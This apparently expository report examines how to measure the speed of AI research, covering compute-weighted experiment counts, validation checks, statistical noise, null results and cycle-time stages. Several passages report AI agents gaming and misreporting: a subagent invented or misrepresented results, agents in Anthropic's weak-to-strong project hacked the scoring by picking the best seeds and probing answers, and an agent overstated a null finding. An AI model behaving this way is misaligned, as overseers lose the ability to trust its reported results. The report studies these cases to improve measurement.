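Compute weighting can make a laboratory look slower when its research becomes more efficient. Suppose the laboratory runs another 110 experiments like those of its first year, but better algorithms let it get each answer with half the compute. The raw count stays at 110, while $N(0.5)$ falls from 200 to about 141 and $N(1)$ falls from 1,100 to 550. The laboratory has learned just as much, but by these two measures it has slowed down by 29% and 50%. In general, if each experiment needs $g$ times less compute, $N(a)$ falls by a factor of $g^a$.

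Good research habits can also lower a compute-weighted count. A team that abandons a hopeless run a tenth of the way through may reach the same decision as if it had finished, with a tenth of the compute. If AI agents become good at spotting such runs, the count could fall because of the improvement it was meant to measure.

Fixed time limits hide efficiency gains in another way. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* limited each trial in one of its tasks to 600 seconds. When agents make the training code faster under a limit like that, a trial gets through more training with the same compute, so its weight in the count doesn't change.

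One correction is to multiply each experiment's compute by the efficiency gained since a base year. In the example, doubling the 550 units restores the original 1,100. But estimates of the yearly gain range from about 2 to 20 times, which would make the corrected count uncertain by a factor of ten at $a = 1$ and still about three at $a = 0.5$. The correction is also circular, because it requires an estimate of algorithmic progress, and the measure is meant to provide early evidence of that progress.

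Faster hardware causes a similar problem that is easier to avoid. A chip that is twice as fast halves the GPU-hours a test takes but leaves the FLOP unchanged, so a developer that replaces its chips should weight experiments by FLOP.

### Reporting by size band

A developer can avoid choosing an exponent by publishing the number of experiments in each of several size bands. The invented laboratory would report 100 small experiments and 10 large ones for the earlier year, and 1,000 small and 5 large for the later one. Readers would see that small experiments had become more common and large ones rarer, and those who wanted a single index could apply their own weights.

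Real experiments come in many sizes, and grouping them into bands hides the differences within each band. If each band covers a tenfold range of compute, its largest experiment has about three times the weight of its smallest at $a = 0.5$. Publishing each band's total compute as well as its count would remove much of this uncertainty. How much detail is useful depends on how skewed the sizes are, and on real clusters they are very skewed.

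An experiment with several runs also has two sizes: its total compute and the compute of its largest run. The learning-rate experiment described earlier used 72 units in total, but its largest runs used 30 each. A sweep of 72 runs of size 1 would have used the same total but would not have shown how the idea behaves at size 30. Total compute is the right measure of the resources an experiment uses, but the largest single run is the better basis for size bands, because the bands are meant to show the scale at which the laboratory tests its ideas.

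OpenAI has published similar data for one short period. In the week after it restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good outcomes.) The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. A count weighted by total compute would have barely changed, even though the laboratory had to rearrange much of its research.

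OpenAI also classified some of these Astra experiments by purpose, and found that between 20 July and 6 August most of them, weighted by GPU allocation, tested safety and security improvements. OpenAI therefore has the data to weight its experiments by GPU allocation and sort them by purpose, at least for this kind of training. It doesn't appear to do either in its chart of experiments per active experimenter, based on the chart's description.

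Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for the automation of AI research, none of which is a count of experiments. The closest is the distribution of compute across research activities, which they consider fairly straightforward for companies to track. They also list it as a candidate for confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Developers could add size bands to the same report with little extra work, because both require labeling each job and recording its compute.

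### Scaling to the largest training run

Bands with fixed compute limits go out of date as the largest training runs grow. An experiment that seemed large in 2023 may be a routine test today. Developers can adjust for this by dividing each experiment's compute by the compute used in their largest current training run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this idea to a whole laboratory. They define the number of near-frontier experiments that it can afford as

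$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{res}}}{K_{\text{tra}}},$$

where $K_{\text{res}}$ is research compute, $K_{\text{tra}}$ is training compute, and $x$ reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If the two amounts of compute are equal and researchers learn nothing from smaller runs, $x$ is 1 and the laboratory can afford one experiment. If they can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the size, $x$ is 1,000 and so is the number of experiments.

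Suppose the invented laboratory's largest training run grows from 10,000 units to 50,000 in a year, in line with the roughly fivefold yearly growth at the frontier. Its research compute rises from 1,100 units to 1,500. With $x$ unchanged, $E$ falls by 73%, even though the raw count rises ninefold that year. Researchers would have to become 3.7 times as good at extrapolating to keep $E$ constant. AI might help them do so, for example by designing small tests that better predict large results, but a count that left out $x$ would not show this benefit.

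Whitfill and Wu point out that algorithmic improvements don't directly change the ratio of research to training compute, because they make both equally more productive. This partly solves the problem with efficiency, but not if the laboratory uses the improvement to run its experiments with less compute while keeping its largest run the same size to get a better model. $E$ then falls unless the laboratory uses the saved compute for more experiments.

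Measuring research input in near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute can reverse a conclusion. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily labour can replace compute in research. Using raw compute as the input, they got an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that labour replaces compute easily. Using near-frontier experiments, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that labour can hardly replace experiments. The price of a unit of compute had fallen relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment had risen faster than wages.

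For these estimates, Whitfill and Wu had the ratio of research to training compute for only one company in one year, OpenAI in 2024, and assumed that it was one to three everywhere. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments had never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The comparison is still a good reason for a developer to publish the actual ratio.

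An experiment of size 100 provides the same information in either year. It becomes less useful only if its result fails to carry over to the larger models, and some results carry over much better than others. Dividing by the size of the largest run treats all results as though they lost value at the same rate, while fixed bands treat them as though they lost none, so it would help to publish both versions.

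### Weighting by cost or information

Weighting experiments by cost counts staff time, data and the use of AI agents as well as compute, which matters for experiments that need few GPUs but many hours of human judgement. However, the cost of similar work can vary enormously. *Deep Researcher Agent* reports an average language-model cost of eight cents for each 24-hour cycle, whereas OpenAI put its median researcher's use of agents in mid-August 2026 at more than $600 a day. Like total compute, a cost-weighted count also mostly tracks spending, so it would fall whenever chips or agents became cheaper and rise if a laboratory started to waste money.

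Ideally, the weight would be what researchers learned. *Return on Experiment* (2026), a preprint about self-driving chemistry laboratories, in which AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out, proposes the measure

$$\text{RoE} = \frac{\Delta I}{C},$$

where $\Delta I$ is the information gained and $C$ the cost. Information means a reduction in the uncertainty of a model's predictions, and the preprint offers three ways to measure it: a fall in the average variance of the predictions, a fall in their entropy, or better predictions of results that the model hasn't seen. Costs include time, materials, money, environmental impact and computing. Laboratories can report the return on each resource separately or, if they state their weights, combine them into one number.

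Suppose an AI research team gives an idea an even chance of working, so its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 1 bit. An experiment that uses 1 unit of compute would raise the team's confidence to 80%, which lowers entropy to 0.72 bits, a gain of 0.28 bits of information. An experiment that uses 100 units would instead raise confidence to 99%, a gain of 0.92 bits. The large experiment is 3.3 times as informative, but the small one provides about 30 times as much information per unit of compute. For this question, the information gained implies an exponent of about 0.26 on experiment size.

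The measure gives a failed experiment as much credit as a successful one. If the small experiment had lowered the team's confidence from 50% to 20%, the gain would again have been 0.28 bits. Repeating a test whose answer is already clear earns little or no credit, whereas every compute-weighted count includes the repeat in full. This difference could matter a great deal when AI agents run the experiments. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a finding that research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do, so a large increase in the number of experiments they run could bring a much smaller increase in knowledge.

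However, this measure can undervalue surprising results. A result that raises a team's confidence in an unlikely idea from 10% to 50% increases entropy by about half a bit, so the experiment has a negative return, although many researchers would consider it the most valuable of the month. The ratio also measures efficiency rather than speed, so a laboratory that ran one cheap and informative experiment a year would score very well. To measure speed, the laboratory would have to add up the information gained each month without dividing by cost.

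A more basic obstacle is that AI developers have no single statistical model covering every idea their researchers might test. A chemistry laboratory searching for the best temperature and catalyst usually has a model of all the possible combinations, from which it can calculate uncertainty, and AI developers can do something similar within a hyperparameter sweep. For other experiments, they would have to record a probability beforehand, and anyone who pretended to be unsure would seem to learn more. *Return on Experiment* would require evidence of calibration, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence come true about 80% of the time. That would expose researchers who habitually understated their confidence, but only after they had made enough predictions to check.

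Without such safeguards, researchers can assign an experiment whatever value they choose. *AutoSciLab* (2024) presents an automated system for scientific discovery and rates it by a gain factor, the product of the relative number, variety and value of its experiments. In one case the system needed a hundredth as many evaluations as a human approach would, so its developers assigned each experiment 100 times the value. The resulting gain factor of 100 only restates the saving in evaluations, though that saving may be real.

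Other researchers working on self-driving laboratories have kept the quantities separate. A proposal described by North Carolina State University would have them publish seven metrics together. One is throughput, expressed as the time needed for one experiment. Another is material usage, whose nearest equivalent in AI research is compute. A third is experimental precision, or how reproducible the results are. Weighting experiments by size or cost cannot make up for missing information about precision, because a laboratory could fill every size band with experiments whose results are not reproducible.

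## When a result counts as validated

Changing which check counts as validation can change the measured cycle time as much as a real speedup would. The usual checks range from quick and weak to slow and convincing. The table follows a hypothetical new optimiser through these checks, from quickest to slowest, with the compute of one small training run as the unit.

| Check | What it guards against | Extra compute | Clock stops |
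|---|---|---|---|
| The runs finish | crashes and missing results | 2 | day 4 |
| The gain exceeds the noise between repeated runs | luck | 24 | day 6 |
| The gain survives fair tuning of the old method | a weak baseline | 30 | day 9 |
| Someone else reproduces the gain | mistakes in code or analysis | 26 | day 15 |
| The gain holds at larger scale | effects that only small models show | 60 | day 27 |
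| The optimiser enters a main training run | improvements nobody can use | none | day 60 |

If the developer stops the clock after the noise check instead of at adoption, its measured cycle time falls from 60 days to 6, even though nobody works any faster.

The average also depends on how many ideas fail early. Suppose 90 of 100 ideas fail the noise check on day 6, and the other ten enter a main training run on day 60. The average cycle time is 11.4 days. If experiments that need little compute then encourage researchers to try weaker ideas, and 95 of 100 fail, the average drops to 8.7 days, and the laboratory looks faster because its ideas are worse. Reporting the times for successful and abandoned ideas separately would avoid this.

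### Telling a gain from noise

A finished run is weak evidence that a result is valid, and even confirming that a run finished is harder now that agents report results to one another. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports five instances in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The supervising agent caught all five because it had instructions to double-check its subagents' work.

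Whether a run has finished also matters. Training recipes usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that the loss curves of different optimisers (lower is better) crossed several times as the rate fell. A team that compares two methods halfway through training saves compute but may pick the worse one.

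Two training runs with otherwise identical settings can give different results if they use different seeds. The seed is a number that determines the model's random starting values and the random order in which it processes the data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard deviation between seeds could reach 2 percentage points of accuracy for models with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so a one-point gain from a single pair of such runs is little evidence of a real improvement.

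The number of runs needed for each method is roughly

$$n = 2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\delta$ the gain the team wants to detect. The two $z$ values set the error rates. For a 5% chance of accepting an idea that does nothing, $z_\alpha$ is 1.64, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size $\delta$, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. Statisticians call the latter chance the power of the test. With these values, $n$ is about 12.4 times $(\sigma/\delta)^2$. A gain as large as the noise takes 13 runs of each method, or 24 more than the two that the team in the table already had. A one-point gain with two points of noise takes about 50 runs of each.

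A team can identify noisy benchmarks without any extra training by comparing scores across checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a science benchmark called ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between late checkpoints also tended to vary more between seeds ($R^2$ of 0.82 for different starting values and 0.86 for different data orders). The team still needs repeated runs to establish that a particular gain is real.

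The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest hosted at *Modded-NanoGPT*, has a formal check for noise. Contestants try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Because results vary between runs, the rules in *modded nanogpt*, a copy from early 2025, require enough run logs to show with *p* < 0.01 that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. The *p*-value is the probability of getting runs at least this good if the true average were exactly 3.28.

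Suppose an entry averages 3.2785 and its runs have a standard deviation of 0.0013. With three runs, the *p*-value is about 0.09 and the entry fails, but with ten runs and the same average, it is about 0.003 and the entry passes.

*modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a record-breaking entry from May 2026, when a run took about 82 seconds. Most ideas the entrants tried made things worse. One change to the model's attention mechanism looked promising, but in its first form every seed finished just above the target loss of 3.28. A redesigned version, in which the model learned how strongly to apply the change, cut training from 1,440 to 1,410 steps and saved 0.685 seconds. The entrants reported ten runs and a *p*-value of about 0.0014. They could test a 0.8% gain this carefully because ten runs take less than 15 minutes.

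Significance doesn't guarantee that two results are comparable. When the organisers re-timed an existing record under updated rules in February 2025, its time rose from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes. That increase of almost four seconds is more than five times the gain in the 2026 entry.

A statistically significant gain may also be too small to matter. The rules for a similar contest, in *record submissions*, require *p* < 0.01 and an improvement of at least 0.005 nats (a unit of loss) over the current leader.

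### What happens when experiments multiply

Even a good noise check lets through many false results when few ideas work. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments in one year and 3,000 in the next, each with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. In the first year, 5% of its ideas work. In the second, only 2% do, because researchers have used up their best ideas or become less selective.

| | First year | Second year |
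|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Ideas that really work | 50 | 60 |
| Working ideas detected | 40 | 48 |
| False positives | 47.5 | 147 |
| All positive results | 87.5 | 195 |
| Share of positives that are true | 46% | 25% |

The number of experiments triples and the number of positive results more than doubles, but real discoveries rise by only a fifth. If the share of good ideas had stayed at 5%, the laboratory would have made 120 real discoveries in the second year instead of 48. The count of positive results would have been 262.5 instead of 195, a proportionally much smaller difference, so someone who saw only that count would find it hard to tell the two situations apart.

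Repeating every positive experiment once with new seeds removes most of the false positives. This leaves about 32 true results and 2 false ones in the first year, and about 38 true and 7 false in the second, so 84% of the second year's surviving results are true. The count of validated results then rises by a third between the two years, much closer to the true increase of a fifth than the count without repeats. The second year's repeats add 195 experiments to the original 3,000, or 6.5%. The laboratory also loses a fifth of its real discoveries, because the repeat, like the original experiment, has only 80% power. METR has used the same principle to re-test gains that agents found on NanoGPT.

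Repeats with new seeds matter even more when researchers pick the best of many runs. If someone runs the same code $N$ times and reports only the best result, that result will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for $N = 10$, 2.5 for $N = 100$, and 3.2 for $N = 1{,}000$. If the noise has a standard deviation of two points, the best of 100 identical runs would look about five points better than average, but a repeat of that run with a new seed would have an expected advantage of zero.

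The same happens when the runs test different ideas, none of which works. At a threshold of *p* < 0.01, the chance that at least one of 100 useless ideas passes is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. Dividing the threshold by the number of attempts would correct for this, but the judges of a public contest see only the submitted entries, so they don't know how many attempts there were. Agents worsen the problem because they can make so many attempts. Prime Intellect, a company that has run agents on an optimiser version of the speedrun, says results there must clear a noise threshold "to prevent seed hacking".

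### Fair baselines and independent reproduction

A gain can be repeatable and still be weak evidence for the new method if the old method had poor settings. Optimisers for language models are an unusually well-documented example. For years most developers used AdamW, while paper after paper claimed that a new optimiser was 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care before comparing them.

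They started from each optimiser's published settings, changed one setting at a time, and kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. AdamW has eight settings, so a single pass with five values for each would take 33 runs, and they needed to tune every optimiser for several combinations of model size and data. To reduce the number of runs, they identified the settings whose best values changed with scale and re-tuned only those on larger models. For the largest models, they predicted the best values from a formula.

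The speedup is the estimated amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the new optimiser used. If the new optimiser used 10 billion tokens (pieces of text) and AdamW would have needed 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Changing only AdamW's learning rate, in a recipe that many of the earlier papers had used as their baseline, made training up to twice as fast. Many of the claimed improvements could therefore have come mostly from comparing new optimisers with an AdamW whose learning rate was badly chosen.

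Comparing two methods at identical settings can still be unfair, because different optimisers need different settings. The best weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks a model's weights, was about 0.1 for the optimiser AdamW and 0.6 for another, Lion. A fair comparison puts equal effort into tuning both methods, which lengthens cycle time even when the idea works.

The size of a gain also depends on the setup, even with a tuned baseline. *modded nanogpt remixed* reports tuned versions of the speedrun task that take 10 minutes 15 seconds with AdamW and 6 minutes 7 seconds with a newer optimiser, Muon. That is a speedup of about 1.7 times, larger than any that Wen, Hall and colleagues found. The two projects measured different things, since one timed the training and the other compared amounts of data, but neither figure is a speedup that Muon gives in every setup.

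Having someone else reproduce a result catches mistakes that running more seeds would repeat. How much it catches depends on what the second person does. Rerunning the original code is becoming easier to automate. Anthropic notes that on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, AI systems could reproduce published results from the supplied code and data about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* sets a harder task, in which an agent gets the code for one speedrun record and must recreate the next, with or without a description of the improvement.

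Rerunning the original code would have reproduced the twofold speedup over AdamW that the inventors of Sophia, an optimiser, claimed for it. They had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but according to Wen, Hall and colleagues, their software didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than normal. With properly shuffled data, Sophia's advantage disappeared for models under half a billion parameters.

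Writing new code avoids inherited errors but makes disagreements harder to interpret. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the optimiser Muon was clearly better than Mars, but Semenov and colleagues, who benchmarked optimisers at about the same time, found that Mars and AdEMAMix both beat Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues think the main reason is that the other group's most thoroughly tuned experiments processed far less text per training step. Both findings may be correct for their own conditions, in which case the reproduction has narrowed the circumstances in which the original applies rather than refuted it.

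Acceptance by a scientific conference is a poor substitute for reproduction. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, from 2014 and 2021, in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Acceptance is also subject to best-of-$N$ selection, because a developer that generates papers cheaply can submit many of them and announce only the acceptances.

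### From small models to large ones

*DataDecide* is a large test of how often small-model results about the choice of training data carry over to large models. Magnusson and colleagues prepared 25 datasets and trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds, for a total of 1,050 models.

They then measured how often the better of two datasets for a small model was also the better one for the largest model. Results from models with 150 million parameters were right for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each small run used only about 2% as much compute as a large one, because larger models were given proportionally more data and compute therefore grew with the square of model size. They also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several small sizes and extrapolating it, but none was more efficient than ranking the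 datasets at one size.

An accuracy of 80% is good for the compute required, but it includes easy pairs, in which one dataset is far better than the other. Accuracy is probably lower for a laboratory that has already made the obvious improvements, because its remaining options are closer in quality.

The choice of benchmark also affects how well small tests work. Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average. The ratio of signal to noise predicted how reliably small models ranked the datasets, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, but neither measure did so alone. This makes sense because a wide spread of scores is useful only if it exceeds the random variation.

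A developer can improve the ratio by averaging several checkpoints or by using a finer measure. Accuracy records only whether an answer is right, while the probability that the model assigns to the right answer can rise long before the answer changes. Using probabilities, Magnusson and colleagues could predict which dataset was better more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, with 0.01% of the large model's compute. This turned nearly useless small tests into good ones for two coding benchmarks but didn't help for two mathematics benchmarks.

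These shortcuts are trustworthy only because someone has checked them against large runs. *DataDecide* used about 820,000 GPU-hours, which would occupy 1,000 GPUs for 34 days. A laboratory doesn't need a study that large for each idea, but it does need to check occasionally that its small tests still predict results at large scale.

Some gains shrink as models get larger. The best optimisers that Wen, Hall and colleagues tested were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with about 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the lower loss no longer improved the average score on ten benchmarks, which was 67.15 with AdamW and 66.98 with Muon. The researchers extrapolated the trend and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, at least with a modest amount of data.

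Yet the developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, adopted a variant of Muon. They may have had good evidence that the advantage persists in their setting, since the extrapolation goes well beyond the sizes that Wen, Hall and colleagues tested. But their choice doesn't prove that it persists because, as Magnusson and colleagues point out, developers usually train one large model with the option they chose, so nobody sees how the alternative would have performed.

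Adoption in a main run shows that the people responsible for that expensive run trusted the idea enough to use it, and that it worked with their hardware and software. Good ideas can fail this check for practical reasons or wait months for the next main run. Adoption is the most relevant end point for measuring a company's overall progress, but a poor measure of how quickly its researchers find things out.

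### Research by agents

Anthropic's weak-to-strong project shows how the same result can look at different checks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem that resembles the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. They scored each method by the performance gap recovered,

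$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{student}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct answers, and $P_{\text{student}}$ its accuracy after training with the method. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half of the gap.

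Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents then recovered 97% in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the agents could invent new methods and submit unlimited solutions for scoring.

Unlimited scoring let the agents optimise against the test data. Some repeatedly tried many seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation of models. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such hacks, and also tested two of the best methods on new tasks. One method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The other recovered 75% in mathematics but reduced performance in coding.

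Finally, the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production infrastructure. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but according to the full write-up, the method tested had recovered 78% of the gap, not 97%. The test therefore doesn't show whether the method that recovered 97% would have transferred. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also suspect that their way of extracting the model's judgements was too simple.

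The project's cycle time was five days when measured to its best score, but it couldn't be measured to an improvement in a production model because no such improvement was validated. Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck in this kind of research could move from having ideas to evaluating them, and recommends that agents test their ideas on several datasets as they go. In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. The best methods significantly reduced all ten kinds of failure studied, including deception and sycophancy.

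Both projects had a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents do without one. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional GPU time for each. The agent reviewed the literature, fixed broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks, but the researchers who wrote the original submissions rejected both of the agent's papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

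A late check can invalidate earlier work. One of the agents was studying ways to control a language model's personality traits, and it built its paper around the advantage of one method. When it gave a rival method the same training budget, the main claim no longer held. If it had run that fair comparison in the first few hours, it would have had several days left to try something else.

Both agents also tested their most ambitious ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and abandoned those ideas within ten hours. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected their drafts, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems, although it used up its model budget in just over two days.

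The evidence is limited to two papers and a handful of runs. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The lead researchers disclose that they are known sceptics of imminent runaway self-improvement. They have released most of their material so that others can judge it, and plan to repeat the test with newer models. Despite these limitations, the agents would have raised any count of experiments while producing very little that the experts considered a result.

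### Does a null result count?

Most experiments show no improvement, so counting null results as validated greatly increases the number of validated results. In the first year of the example above, 912.5 of the 1,000 experiments are negative, and 902.5 of these are correct. A laboratory that counted null results would have more than 900 correct findings instead of 40. It could raise the number further by testing ideas that had no chance of working.

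Some null results should still count, because researchers can learn from them which ideas to stop working on. How much they learn depends on the experiment's statistical power. If an idea has a 5% chance of working, a negative result from an experiment with 80% power lowers that chance to about 1%. With only 20% power, the chance is still 4.2%, so the team has learned almost nothing. The two experiments look identical in a log that records only "no improvement".

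A reasonable rule is to count a null result as validated if the experiment rules out the smallest gain that would have mattered. Suppose a team would adopt any change that saves at least 2% of training compute. It can drop the idea if its 95% confidence interval for the saving runs from −1% to +1%, but an interval from −5% to +6% leaves open whether the change saves enough to adopt. Repeated seeds and fair tuning are as important here as when validating a gain, because poor settings for the new method can hide a real improvement.

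The conclusion must also be no broader than the test. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the second agent looked for signals inside a model that could be used to detect when the model's data has changed. After several signals failed, it concluded that none would work, which one of the human authors called "a huge leap". If the tests had been strong enough, the failures might have supported a null result for those signals only. The agent had to submit something, which may have pushed it towards the stronger claim.

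Null results from small models may not hold for larger ones, just as gains may not. Wen, Qiu and colleagues mention that methods involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. A team can record such an idea as "no gain at this size" and stop timing it without ruling it out for larger models.

A developer that wants to report null results should therefore list them separately from validated gains and state the effect size that each one rules out. The list would also be useful inside the company. Human researchers rarely write up their failures, but Anthropic's agents logged every dead end by default. A later researcher who finds one of these entries needs to know whether the idea failed or the experiment was too weak to detect an effect.

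## Splitting idea-to-result time into waiting, running and human work

Whether faster coding would shorten a cycle time of 20 days depends on how those days were spent. If the idea sat in a queue for 15 of them, better coding agents would barely matter, but if researchers spent those 15 days writing and debugging code, agents could save most of them. To find out, a developer has to record when an idea passes from one stage to the next, which takes seven timestamps.

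| Timestamp | What marks it | Stage that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis logged | someone writes down the idea and its test | none, the clock starts |
| Code ready | the code passes a short trial run | human preparation |
| Run submitted | the scheduler receives the job | human preparation |
| Run started | the job gets its chips | queue wait |
| Run finished | the last run needed for the test ends | run time |
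| Analysis done | someone writes down the result | human analysis |
| Decision made | the team accepts the idea, drops it or plans another test | human analysis |

Two of these dates can reveal hidden delays. A long gap between ready code and submission may mean the researcher is waiting for permission to use the compute, and a long gap between analysis and decision may only be the wait for the next team meeting.

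Most ideas need several rounds of testing. For an idea with $k$ iterations, cycle time is

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(P_i + Q_i + R_i + A_i\right),$$

where $P_i$ is human preparation in iteration $i$, $Q_i$ queue wait, $R_i$ run time and $A_i$ human analysis, including the decision. In the earlier example of a learning-rate schedule, the large comparison took 12 of the 20 days: four in the queue, five running and three for analysis and the decision.

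All four terms are calendar time, so five days of preparation may contain only ten hours of work, with the rest going to sleep, meetings and other projects. When an agent takes over some of the work, the developer should keep the same stage boundaries so it can compare the new times with the old ones.

If an iteration consists of several runs, the formula should use the waiting and running times of the one that finishes last. Suppose nine runs start at once and take a day each, while a tenth waits two days and then also runs for a day. The researcher has the full result after three days, two in the queue and one running. Averaging over the ten runs would understate the total as 1.2 days, with only 0.2 in the queue.

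The number of iterations can matter more than the length of any stage. *VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to continue training an existing model but, in three attempts, pointed the software at the wrong folder, so training started from random values. After the agent corrected the path, keeping the data and learning rate from the last failed attempt, the model solved 12 of the 50 validation problems that agents use for feedback, up from none. However, the system it finally submitted scored no higher on the hidden test than the one it had started with. A log would list the failed attempts mostly under run time, although a preparation error caused them. An assistant that catches such errors before submitting a job saves a whole iteration, including its queue wait and run time.

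### Missing and misleading dates

The scheduler records when a run enters the queue, starts and finishes. People have to supply the other dates, and the date the idea arose is probably the least reliable. An idea may come up in conversation in March, appear in a planning document in April and reach the experiment log in May, when coding begins. After adopting agents, a developer's measured cycle times could fall only because researchers now log each idea when they hand it to an agent. Measuring from the earliest written record in any source would reduce this problem.

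Unfinished ideas are harder to handle. Suppose a team has ten ideas. Six have finished, after 5, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 20 days. Of the four still open, two are 9 days old and two are 30 days old. The median for the finished ideas is 11 days, but this leaves out the four open ideas, two of which have already taken 30 days. Statisticians call the open ideas censored, because we know only that their final times will exceed their current ages.

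The Kaplan–Meier method makes use of this partial information. It estimates the share of ideas still open after $t$ days as

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right),$$

where $d_j$ is the number of ideas that finish at time $t_j$ and $n_j$ the number known to have lasted at least that long. The first two finishes reduce the share to 90% and then 80%. The two 9-day-old ideas then leave the calculation, so the finish on day 10 is one out of six and lowers the share to 67%. It falls to 53% on day 12 and 40% on day 15. The estimated median is therefore 15 days, not 11.

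This method assumes that an open idea has the same prospects as any other idea of its age. Forgotten ideas violate this assumption because nobody is going to finish them. A developer could count any idea with no activity for 30 days as dropped on the date of its last activity.

Censoring can also make research appear to speed up. If a developer reviews its log on 1 October, every idea it started and finished in September took less than 30 days, whereas ideas from January have had up to nine months to finish. The September ideas will look faster even if nothing has changed. A fairer comparison would use the share of each month's ideas that finished within 30 days of starting, and leave out any month whose ideas haven't all had 30 days to finish.

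A few long projects can distort the average too. If nine ideas take 5 days and one takes 100, the mean is 14.5 days and the median is 5. The median better describes a typical idea, but the medians of the stages don't generally add up to the median total. Suppose three ideas each take ten days. One spends eight days on human work, another eight in the queue and the third eight running, with one day in each of the other two stages. The median for every stage is one day, so the medians add up to three days, although every idea took ten. A developer that breaks the time down by stage should therefore report means for the stages, and add the median and 90th percentile for the total.

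The hours people spend on an idea are hard to measure when they work on several projects at once. In a February update on its productivity research, METR (2026) reported that some developers found it hard to say how long they had spent on a task, because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. Calendar timestamps avoid this problem because nobody has to work out afterwards how they split their time, but they can't show how much labour an agent saved.

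Even agents working alone leave incomplete records of their time. Peng and colleagues tried to break down how several agents had spent their time, but couldn't do so for two runs. One log contained markers such as "mid" and "last" without durations, and the other had only one timestamp. In a third run, 36% of the elapsed time fell into gaps between recorded activities.

### Where the time goes

Nobody appears to have published a stage-by-stage breakdown for researchers at a leading AI company. The closest evidence for human researchers is Owen's eight interviews from 2024, before agents could do much of this work. Six of the eight researchers stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that these took little separate time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. One said that debugging, counted as everything after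 the code first fails, took about 70% of their coding time, and expected a fairly complex method to need five rounds of it.

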